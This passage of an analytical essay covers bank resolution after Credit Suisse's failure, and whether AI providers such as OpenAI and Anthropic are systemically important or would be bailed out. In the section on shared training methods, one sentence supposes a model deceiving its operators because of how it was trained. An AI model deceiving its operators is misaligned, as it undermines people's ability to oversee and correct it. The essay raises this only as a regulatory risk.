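The fear of contagion is harder to assess. The FSB interviewed 13 large investors, most of whom had expected a resolution and thought Credit Suisse's problems were specific to that bank. A Swiss expert group found that most of its interviewees considered the risk of a global crisis much lower than Swiss officials did. But these interviews took place after the panic had passed, and nobody had to act on the answers.

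Resolution also faced practical obstacles. US investors held many of the bonds, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, thought the required disclosures would be hard to produce over a weekend. The public lending facility existed only in draft legislation, so the government would have needed emergency powers for a resolution as well.

The Swiss authorities had also never planned to sell all of Credit Suisse as part of a resolution, because they thought it was too large and complex. The FSB suggests that such a sale could have transferred the bank to UBS while wiping out Credit Suisse's shareholders and making its bail-in bondholders bear some of the loss. The government would still have needed a decree to override UBS's shareholders.

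UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023, after Credit Suisse had repaid its government-backed loans. The public had taken a large risk but suffered no direct loss. Switzerland was left with a single giant bank whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual economic output.

### The dispute over the written-off bonds

The AT1 bonds had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion but a market value of only about CHF 5 billion just before the takeover. The prepared resolution would have wiped out both the bondholders and the shareholders, who normally lose their money first. In the takeover, the shareholders got CHF 3 billion and the bondholders got nothing. Regulators in Britain, Hong Kong and the euro area quickly issued statements to reassure investors in similar bonds.

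FINMA argued that the bonds' contracts allowed the write-down once the state gave extraordinary support, and the government had added a clause to its emergency decree authorizing the write-down. On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court overturned FINMA's order. According to Mondaq, the court found that no event had occurred that allowed a write-down under the contracts, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and that FINMA had no clear legal basis for the order. The court also held the emergency clause unconstitutional, according to JURIST (2025).

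The judgment covered the first of about 360 cases and did not decide what the bondholders should get. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. It is unclear who would pay if the bondholders win. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reports that UBS might be liable for billions.

Courts have mostly sided with the authorities since then. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to give three bondholders confidential files on the talks between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026). In July a US appeals court rejected a suit against Switzerland because the country had acted as a regulator, not a private market participant (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026). Another Swiss decision upheld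 the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026).

In October 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the government had lawfully canceled or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's senior managers, as *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports. The ruling reversed a decision by the same lower court that had ruled for the bondholders. According to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), the Supreme Court thought the lower court had read the law too narrowly. That is mildly encouraging for FINMA in the bond case, which was still pending on October 22, 2026, but that case also depends on the wording of the bond contracts.

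### Is resolution any use in a panic?

Zhang's objection that resolution can't calm a general panic rests partly on earlier crises. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed every US bank, let each reopen only after officials approved it, and signed a law creating deposit insurance. In 2008 the most effective measures supported whole markets, and in 2023 the Fed's lending scheme was open to banks across the country.

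This seems right, but it is an argument for having other tools as well. The US government used both kinds of tool in 2023, closing SVB and wiping out its owners while supporting other banks. That general support did not save First Republic, so officials still needed a way to deal with individual failures.

Zhang offers Continental Illinois and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, as cases where resolution might have worked. Neither example is very convincing, because the FDIC protected all of Continental's creditors and fourteen firms put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund so that it could meet its obligations. These cases suggest that helping one firm can prevent a wider crisis, but they don't show that the authorities could have imposed losses on its creditors without causing one.

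Zhang also doubts that officials will try an untested procedure in a panic, and in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* compares them to a boxer whose plan lasts until the first punch. The best evidence is Credit Suisse. Zhang considers its problems specific to the bank, which should have made it a good candidate for resolution, but the authorities still preferred a merger after months of preparing.

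Experience seems to make officials more willing to act. The Fed took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs in the 2008 crisis, but launched thirteen in two months during the 2020 pandemic, partly because it could copy the old ones. This supports Zhang's proposal to practice resolution on smaller firms.

The FSB was much more favorable, concluding that the international framework was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative, though it wanted better public lending facilities and more flexible plans. FINMA says it would have used the resolution plan if the merger talks had failed. But the FSB was reviewing its own standard, and it consulted the authorities that had handled the failures. Because the plan was never carried out, it can show that officials were prepared, but not that customers would have returned the following Monday.

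Better evidence for resolution comes from Spain. Banco Popular, the country's sixth-largest bank, had about €147 billion of assets and a large stock of bad property loans. Depositors ran in the spring of 2017. On the night of June 6, the European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board wiped out the shareholders and AT1 bondholders, converted about €700 million of other junior debt into shares, and sold the bank to Santander for €1. Popular opened as usual the next morning. Depositors and senior bondholders lost nothing, and the government contributed no money.

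Banco Popular's resolution in June 2017 showed that officials can be willing to use resolution on a large bank, and that investors can take sudden losses without starting a panic. But markets were calm at the time, Popular was much smaller than Credit Suisse, and Santander was ready to buy it. Europe's new rules also had not ended public support. Later that month, Italy committed almost €5 billion in cash, plus guarantees, to wind up two banks much smaller than Popular.

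The Bank of England achieved something similar in March 2023 when it used its resolution powers to sell SVB's small British subsidiary to HSBC for £1. In both cases a strong buyer restored confidence, and investors took losses under resolution law. Credit Suisse also had a strong buyer, but there was no plan to combine the sale with losses for investors in the usual order. I think the Swiss episode was therefore a failure of planning as well as nerve.

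### Changes to the rules since 2023

After the failures, US regulators asked insured banks for more detailed resolution plans, but later began to ease the requirements. The FDIC relaxed its rules in April 2025 and said in December that it would propose making the changes permanent, according to regreport.info's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025). In January 2026 Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, called for a broader rethink that might end these plans altogether, as Hill (2026) reports in *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*.

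On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board proposed raising the asset threshold for these plans from $50 billion to $100 billion, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 48 to 32. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the proposal would also cut more than half of the required content and have every covered bank file every three years. The FDIC would no longer judge whether a plan was credible, according to KPMG (2026). The proposal concerns the FDIC's plans for insured banks, not the living wills that the largest groups file under Title I.

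The higher threshold would still have covered SVB, Signature and First Republic. Shorter plans are also defensible. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* explains that the FDIC wants practical information it could use in a failure, instead of a bank's own strategy for being wound up. The FSB had found that regulators were short of this kind of information in 2023. Dropping the credibility test is harder to defend, because a bank has less reason to prepare a plan carefully if nobody will reject it.

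In a 2024 statement, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) said that any financial firm whose failure could be systemic should be subject to a resolution regime, according to Finadium's *FSB flags resolution and LAC rules for “banks systemic in failure”*. Some jurisdictions, including Britain, the EU and Hong Kong, also require banks below the global top tier to hold loss-absorbing debt and capital (FSB, 2024).

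Switzerland has concentrated on UBS's capital. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS should fund its stakes in foreign subsidiaries entirely with capital, and estimated that the bank would need about $26 billion more of it. Suppose the parent bank values a subsidiary at 100 and has funded it with 60 of capital and 40 of debt. If it has to sell the subsidiary for 50 in a crisis, it will have only 10 left after repaying the debt. If it had funded the subsidiary entirely with capital, it would have 50 left. Selling a foreign business would then be much less likely to endanger the parent. Protecting the parent matters more now that Credit Suisse is gone, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS.

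## Whether AI providers are systemically important

Every year, regulators score the world's largest banks on how much harm their failure would do, and make the high scorers hold more capital. AI providers have no comparable score. The categories used for banks are still a good starting point for assessing AI providers, because they separate a firm's size from its links to other firms and from the difficulty of replacing its services. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were extremely important to the companies that sell them computing power, but it was much less clear how much work would stop if one of their models disappeared.

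### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees minimum standards for banks worldwide. Its *Global systemically important banks* sets out a method for scoring a bank's systemic importance. Size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity each make up 20 percent of the score.

Most categories contain several indicators. For substitutability, these are the payments a bank processes, the assets it looks after for customers, and the new shares and bonds it helps to sell. The committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and expresses the result in basis points. If a bank processes €100 trillion of payments and the whole sample processes €2,000 trillion, it scores

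€100 trillion ÷ €2,000 trillion × 10,000 = 500.

The category score is the average of its indicators, and the overall score is the average of the five categories. The committee gives this invented example:

| Category | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Size | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500 (836.7 before a cap) |
| Complexity | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 62.5 |
| Average | 282.5, rounded to 283 |

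The committee capped the substitutability score because that category had more influence than intended on the overall scores of banks that dominate payments, safekeeping or underwriting. Without the cap, this bank would score 350. The cap therefore limits the influence of the category that probably matters most for AI.

These figures come from the 2019 version of the method, which had 12 indicators. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) refers to thirteen, but the five categories remain. A bank that scores above 130 goes into one of several buckets, each with its own capital surcharge. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) gives the number of banks in each bucket in November 2026:

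| Score | Extra capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are) needs an extra $10 billion of capital in the lowest bucket and $25 billion in JPMorgan's. Regulators include an empty top bucket to discourage banks from becoming even more systemically important. If a bank moved into it, regulators would add another above it, according to the BIS's *The G-SIB framework* (2018).

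The score estimates how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A very cautious bank can therefore score higher than a reckless one. The same distinction is useful for AI, because a provider's healthy finances don't make its customers less dependent on it.

### Applying the categories to AI

Basel's categories apply to AI better than its scoring does. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power and attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. If contract value were a Basel indicator, the two companies would score about 4,700 and 4,300, far above the threshold of 130. But by the same method, the only maker of a trivial product would score 10,000. The Basel method ranks firms within an industry already considered important, so it can't show that the industry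 itself is important.

The leading AI providers have large but not gigantic revenues. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI told investors that its revenue was approaching $50 billion a year at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies and OpenAI doesn't. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June, but a high valuation mostly shows how much its shareholders could lose.

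The complexity indicators for banks include derivatives and assets without market prices, because these make a bank slower and more expensive to wind up. An AI provider's complexity lies more in its supply contracts. Anthropic, for example, buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. Anyone trying to keep its models running after a bankruptcy would have to persuade enough of these companies to continue supplying it.

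Cross-border activity matters for a similar reason. The Basel Committee counts a bank's foreign assets and debts partly because a bank with global reach is harder to resolve. The leading Western AI providers are American, so a British hospital or insurer could lose access to a model because of a US court case or government decision.

The remaining two categories, interconnectedness and substitutability, correspond to financial and functional importance. A provider is financially important if its failure would cause large losses to its lenders, suppliers and investors, and functionally important if people couldn't do necessary work without its models. A developer that has borrowed heavily but has few users could be financially but not functionally important.

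### Who would lose money

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mainly for computing capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments fell outside that total. The disclosed commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

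Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is unlike a bank's debt because most of its suppliers have yet to provide the computing power, whereas a bank's creditors have already handed over their money. Some payments run until 2045, and $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

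OpenAI has made no public filing of this kind, so outsiders have to add up its deals. AIStockWire's total of $730.4 billion counts contracts at face value, including some that only set a maximum. An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein estimated a lower $614 billion in spending up to 2030, assuming every contract goes ahead as planned (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The analyst expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031 and notes that OpenAI owes the money gradually, as suppliers deliver the capacity.

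A supplier's loss depends on what it has already spent and on who else wants its computers. Suppose a cloud company borrows $20 billion to build a data center for a customer that has promised to pay $6 billion a year for five years. The customer goes bankrupt after one year. If the cloud company can find new tenants at 90 percent of the old price, it collects

$6 billion + 4 × $5.4 billion = $27.6 billion.

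If it gets only half the old price, it collects

$6 billion + 4 × $3 billion = $18 billion,

which is less than it borrowed, even before interest and running costs. An AI provider that fails because of its own mistakes might leave its suppliers almost unharmed. If it fails because demand for AI has collapsed, its suppliers will be looking for new tenants when nobody wants to rent. The fire sales of 2008 followed a similar pattern.

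Oracle is the clearest case, with about $300 billion of contracts on AIStockWire's list, all of them with OpenAI. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle sold stock and bonds in November 2026 to pay for the work, then announced that the contract was fully funded. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that the plan also included financing from Oracle's own suppliers. If OpenAI stopped paying, the losses could reach Oracle's investors and suppliers, including those who had never dealt with OpenAI.

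Share prices suggest that investors see these links. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than the roughly $70 billion many investors had believed. That day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 8 percent, while Oracle fell 6 percent and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3 percent. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the record shows only the order of events, not that the report caused the falls. The falls were also modest, and the reported figure was lower partly because of how revenue was defined.

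Some of the companies that supply AI providers also own shares in them. In early 2026 Amazon held convertible notes and preferred shares in Anthropic worth $74.2 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), and it later agreed to invest more. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and data centers within a decade. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose money on its investment and lose a major customer.

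These links are large, but they are less dangerous than those between Continental Illinois and the small banks that kept money there. Amazon has no depositors who can withdraw their money on demand, and a fall in the value of its stake would hurt its shareholders without stopping its services. Bernstein also thinks the big cloud companies face little risk from these contracts in the short term. It is more concerned about specialist computing firms that depend on expensive borrowing and will need to keep finding tenants once the shortage of computing power eases.

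The important unknown is who lent to those firms. Pension funds could probably absorb the loss slowly, but if banks or funds with nervous short-term creditors hold much of the debt, an AI bankruptcy could become an ordinary financial crisis. Much of the argument about AI bailouts comes from this possibility.

### What work would stop

In the first half of 2026, businesses that pay by usage provided $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The research firm PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers each worth over $1 million a year, and estimated that existing customers were increasing their spending by at least 40 percent a year.

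Spending is a poor guide to dependence, though. A hospital might pay very little for a model that its night shift can't manage without, while a company might spend millions on one that drafts advertisements and that it could do without tomorrow. Banks have the same problem when they write living wills, since their critical functions are often not the profitable ones.

Surveys measure use more directly. Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found in 2024 that about three quarters of UK financial firms used AI. General-purpose models accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but very few were fully autonomous. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites these results as evidence that AI has moved into services that firms must keep running, such as credit decisions and transaction monitoring.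 The survey almost certainly understates current use, given that Anthropic's first-half revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026.

Shelby proposes sorting each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. British financial firms already have to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the maximum disruption to that service they consider tolerable. Suppose an insurer could handle claims by hand for 5 days before customers suffered serious harm, but needed 20 days to install and test another model. Its customers would suffer serious harm for 15 days. An insurer that could switch in 3 days would avoid this harm, even if it used the model ten times as much.

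Adding up these gaps across all of a provider's customers would measure its functional importance much better than revenue does. But each customer can see only its own dependence, and as Shelby notes, a single firm can't see that its competitors all rely on the same model.

A model can also fail while it is still running. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model that keeps responding on time while its decisions get worse because the applicants have changed. A provider could cause something similar for many customers at once by changing the model behind a service, and conventional monitoring would show no interruption.

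### Could customers just use a rival?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that can do many of the same jobs, which is the best reason to doubt that any one of them is systemically important. A customer may be able to switch its software to another company's API fairly quickly, and many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic, far less than Anthropic had committed to its own suppliers.

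Testing is the practical difficulty in switching models. A rival model may accept the same request and return an answer in the same format, but make different mistakes. Models can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so comparing two sets of outputs line by line isn't enough. This hardly matters for drafting emails, but a firm that uses a model to approve loans would want to test the replacement carefully before it switched. Cases in which users had to leave a provider, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude, are better evidence of switching times than the contracts are.

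Rivals also need enough spare computing power. Suppose three providers handle 40, 35 and 25 percent of all requests, and each could handle 10 percent more than it does now. If the largest one stops, the others can take on only

10% × (35 + 25) = 6,

which leaves 34 of the lost 40 without a home. This resembles the shortage of healthy buyers that Acharya and Yorulmazer described in banking.

The shortage after a bankruptcy might not last, because the failed provider's data centers would still exist and their owners would be eager to rent them to a rival. The switch could take a while if the rival had to adapt its software to different chips. Similarly, a government that shut down one dangerous model could let other models use the same computers. But if a fire or power failure caused the shortage, the computers themselves would be unavailable.

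The strongest reason for caution is that the rivals depend on the same suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both buy computing power from Amazon and Microsoft, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Nvidia is involved in the plans of both. Suppose two providers each have an independent 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. Both will fail in the same year with a probability of

2% × 2% = 0.04%.

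If there is also a 1 percent chance that a shared supplier fails and stops both companies, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04 percent to about 1.04 percent, which is 26 times higher. A customer with contracts at both would be much less safe than it thought. The example exaggerates in one respect, because large AI providers spread their work over several clouds. Losing one supplier would probably slow them down or force them to ration service, and only a wider failure would stop them.

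Shared training methods create a different problem. If investigators found that one company's model was deceiving its operators because of how it was trained, they would have to ask whether rivals' models trained in similar ways had the same fault. The obvious replacements might then be unsafe too. This would matter little if the company went bankrupt, but if its model had to be shut down, a government could have to withdraw several models at once, a problem similar to "too many to fail" in banking.

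Competition protects customers better from one provider's bankruptcy than from a fault that several providers share. Even in a bankruptcy, it helps most if customers have already tested an alternative.

### What regulators have designated

British regulators have approached this problem through financial regulation. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching financial firms' reliance on cloud companies since 2018. It concluded in 2021 that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate such a supplier as a "critical third party".

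The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on July 13, 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, reports that the Treasury found more than 65 percent of UK organizations relied on these four for their infrastructure. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, data and payment services, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

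None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and had designated 19 suppliers by July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. None of those eight is a stand-alone AI developer either.

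Some AI models may still fall under these regimes indirectly. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Claude, and Google and Microsoft also sell AI through their clouds. But British oversight covers only the services that are systemically important to finance, so designating a cloud company doesn't automatically cover every model it sells. Designation also gives regulators no direct authority over the separate company that made the model.

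The powers are also limited. Regulators can demand information from a designated supplier, test whether it could recover from a disruption, and make rules for it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation is not authorization. Designated suppliers don't face the capital surcharges that apply to banks. That seems reasonable, since extra capital would help a supplier survive losses but would do nothing about an outage or a dangerous model.

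The absence of AI developers from the list is weak evidence that they are unimportant. Regulators designate suppliers in stages, and the Bank of England has been considering cloud providers for years. In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee had already identified the concentration of AI model suppliers as a possible systemic risk, and Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI providers to join the list. Designating cloud providers first does make sense, because a cloud failure could take down several AI providers along with the banks' other systems.

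### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but to mean large-scale harm, for example to public safety or health, that a general-purpose model might cause because it is unusually capable. The act presumes that a model is capable enough if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The definition does mention a model's reach, and the European Commission can consider how many businesses use a model when deciding whether to classify one below the threshold. But classification mainly requires the developer to test the model, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It doesn't require the developer to keep the service available or help customers replace it. Shelby criticizes AI regulation in general because a company can use an accurate, fair and well-documented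 model and still have no way to operate without it.

Bank regulators worry about the harm caused when a service stops, while the AI Act deals mostly with the harm a model might do while it is running. A powerful new model with ten customers could therefore count as a systemic risk under the act, even if withdrawing it would cause little disruption. An older, less capable model might fall below the act's threshold for systemic risk even if thousands of clinics relied on it. A government would find it hardest to act on a model that was both dangerous to keep running and harmful to withdraw.

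## Whether governments would rescue a failing AI company

By early December 2026 no large AI provider had gone bankrupt, so nobody had tested whether a government would save one. US officials and members of Congress had said several times that they would not. Earlier rescues suggest that the decision would depend mostly on how the company failed. If one provider ran out of money while its rivals were healthy, the government would have little reason to step in. If the whole industry crashed and endangered banks and pension funds, a rescue would be likely, though the money might go to the lenders instead of the AI companies.

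### The backstop episode

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in a Wall Street Journal interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the loans that pay for AI chips. When the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly," according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to OpenAI.

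A backstop of this kind is a loan guarantee. The government repays the loan if the borrower doesn't, so lenders charge less interest. On a hypothetical $10 billion loan, cutting the interest rate from 9 to 5 percent would save the borrower $400 million a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk that had justified the higher rate. The government would make this promise explicitly and in advance, whereas a bailout comes after a company gets into trouble.

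In a podcast published the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort" for AI. Many people took the two remarks together as a request for a bailout.

Both executives backed away from their remarks within a day or so. Friar said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Altman wrote on November 6 that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He also said his remark to Cowen was about catastrophes, such as a criminal using AI to attack critical infrastructure, not about a company's debts. His account is a reasonable reading of the interview, since a government may have to pay for the damage an AI system does without owing anything to the system's owner.

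David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A day later, unnamed officials said that the administration had no plans even to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

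Sacks's argument that other companies would take over from a failed one is good if a single company fails because of its own mistakes. It is much weaker if investors lose faith in AI generally, because those other companies would be short of money too.

### What politicians have said since

In a letter of November 18, 2025, Senator Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to save it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Warren asked Sacks and another White House official, Michael Kratsios, whether they had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop". But an implicit guarantee depends only on what lenders expect, so it can exist without any preparation by officials.

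Sacks had not answered Warren's first letter by January 28, 2026, when she wrote to Altman. She pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not help for the industry as a whole. In October 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It had also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centers need. OpenAI would benefit greatly from such programs even if none of them named the company.

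In August 2026, Jeff Schmid of the Federal Reserve asked whether AI was becoming too big to fail, referring to the sector rather than a single company. Stanciuc reports that Schmid wanted policymakers to compare the AI boom with earlier ones, because when so much investment goes into one sector, its troubles can spread to the rest of the economy.

Meanwhile some politicians and executives had begun to discuss public ownership. In June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic stayed out. Altman then suggested that all the leading AI companies give the government 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI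 reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Debate continued into the autumn, when Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that the idea would concentrate even more power in Washington.

A public stake in an AI company would make it harder for the government to refuse a rescue, though it would not require one. At investors' June valuation of $965 billion, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion. Officials who let the company fail would wipe out an asset they had told voters belonged to the public. Lenders would also see that the stake made a rescue more likely.

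On October 29, 2026, Representative Greg Casar (2026) introduced a House resolution opposing government rescues of AI companies. It names the emergency tools that officials might use, including Section 13(3) lending by the Fed, capital injections, debt guarantees and the Exchange Stabilization Fund. That Treasury fund exists to manage the dollar, but officials used it in 2008 to guarantee money market funds. The resolution calls for insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, and insolvent financial companies through the resolution process already in law. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that thirteen Democrats backed the resolution six days before their party won control of Congress, and that one of them, Maxine Waters, was expected to chair the House committee on financial services.

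Senator Schiff published "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail" in the Wall Street Journal three weeks later, while AI shares were falling. He put the loss at $500 billion in the first six days of a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. He also asked regulators to deal with risky debt before a crisis, at regional banks and pension funds as well as on Wall Street, and cited Silicon Valley Bank as a warning. This is the more useful half of the proposal because it would reduce the damage from a crash. Schiff also planned a Senate resolution against bailouts, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), which cites Semafor.

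Casar's resolution would express only the opinion of the House and would not take away any official's powers. Even a binding ban would suffer from the time inconsistency that Stern described. Congress had already gone further in 2010, when it barred the Fed from using Section 13(3) to save a single company. The section now allows loans only through programs open to many borrowers, and not to insolvent ones. The Fed could not lend to a single AI provider as it did to AIG, but it could set up a program for a whole market, as it did for large companies' bonds in 2020.

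### The Nvidia intervention

The events at Nvidia in November 2026 are better evidence of how this administration might behave than any of the statements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after news reports about his personal relationships raised national security concerns. The company's shares fell more than 29 percent between the end of October and November 20, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Only part of that drop was due to the scandal. *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) reports that AI shares had already fallen after the midterm elections because investors feared that Democrats would slow the construction of data centers.

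Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and on November 23 Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. "I convinced them," Trump told CNBC. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that when Trump was asked whether the market's fall had played a part, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." Nvidia's shares rose 34 percent that day. Trump owned between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, though the White House says that outside advisers run his investments.

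Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's one-man board*, calls this one of the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history. A president overturned a company's decision partly because AI shares were falling, and justified it by the needs of the American economy. It was not a bailout, since Nvidia was solvent and highly profitable, the government spent nothing, and no creditor needed protection. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, discusses the episode alongside the administration's involvement in Intel and U.S. Steel. The Intel case is closer to a rescue. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the struggling chipmaker, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised.

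### Why lenders might expect a rescue

An AI crash could hurt many people who have never lent directly to an AI company. Schiff lists banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds among the lenders to data centers, often through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to borrow for one project. These vehicles make it hard to see who would bear a loss. In 2008, officials similarly did not know who would bear losses on Lehman's contracts, so after Lehman failed they protected whole classes of creditors.

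If this happened again, the government could let the AI company go bankrupt and still rescue the institutions that lent to it. Much of the benefit of saving AIG likewise went to the banks that had relied on its promises. Casar's resolution also opposes special help for financial firms exposed to AI. Officials would find this part hardest to respect, because they would have to let ordinary savers lose money to punish somebody else's bad investment.

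A fall in share prices could hurt the economy even if AI companies had no debt. Casar's resolution puts the combined value of ten or fewer giant AI-related companies at more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of US annual output. That overstates how much depends on AI, because it includes companies that earn most of their money from other things. Still, a 30 percent fall would destroy about $8 trillion of paper wealth, and many households would spend less. The Federal Reserve would probably respond by cutting interest rates, which would help every heavily indebted company in the industry. Farhi and Tirole described this kind of help, which the authorities can't limit to the firms that deserve it.

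The remaining reason is strategic. A government that relies on a company's models for defense or intelligence, or fears falling behind China, may not want the company's researchers to scatter or a foreign buyer to acquire its models. Leicht's essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, written a few weeks after Friar's remark, accepts that the United States has a clear interest in keeping American companies at the frontier. That doesn't mean the country needs OpenAI in particular. But Leicht doubts that officials could make this distinction in practice, because OpenAI has so many deals with other companies and foreign governments, and has become nearly synonymous with AI, that its failure might bring down the rest of the industry.

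### Whether subsidies are already a bailout

Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that a rescue has already begun and that people waiting for a dramatic bailout will miss it. In their November 2025 op-ed, "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business", which Warren's letters cite, they argue that public money and favorable rules already support AI companies and would protect them if private investors pulled back.

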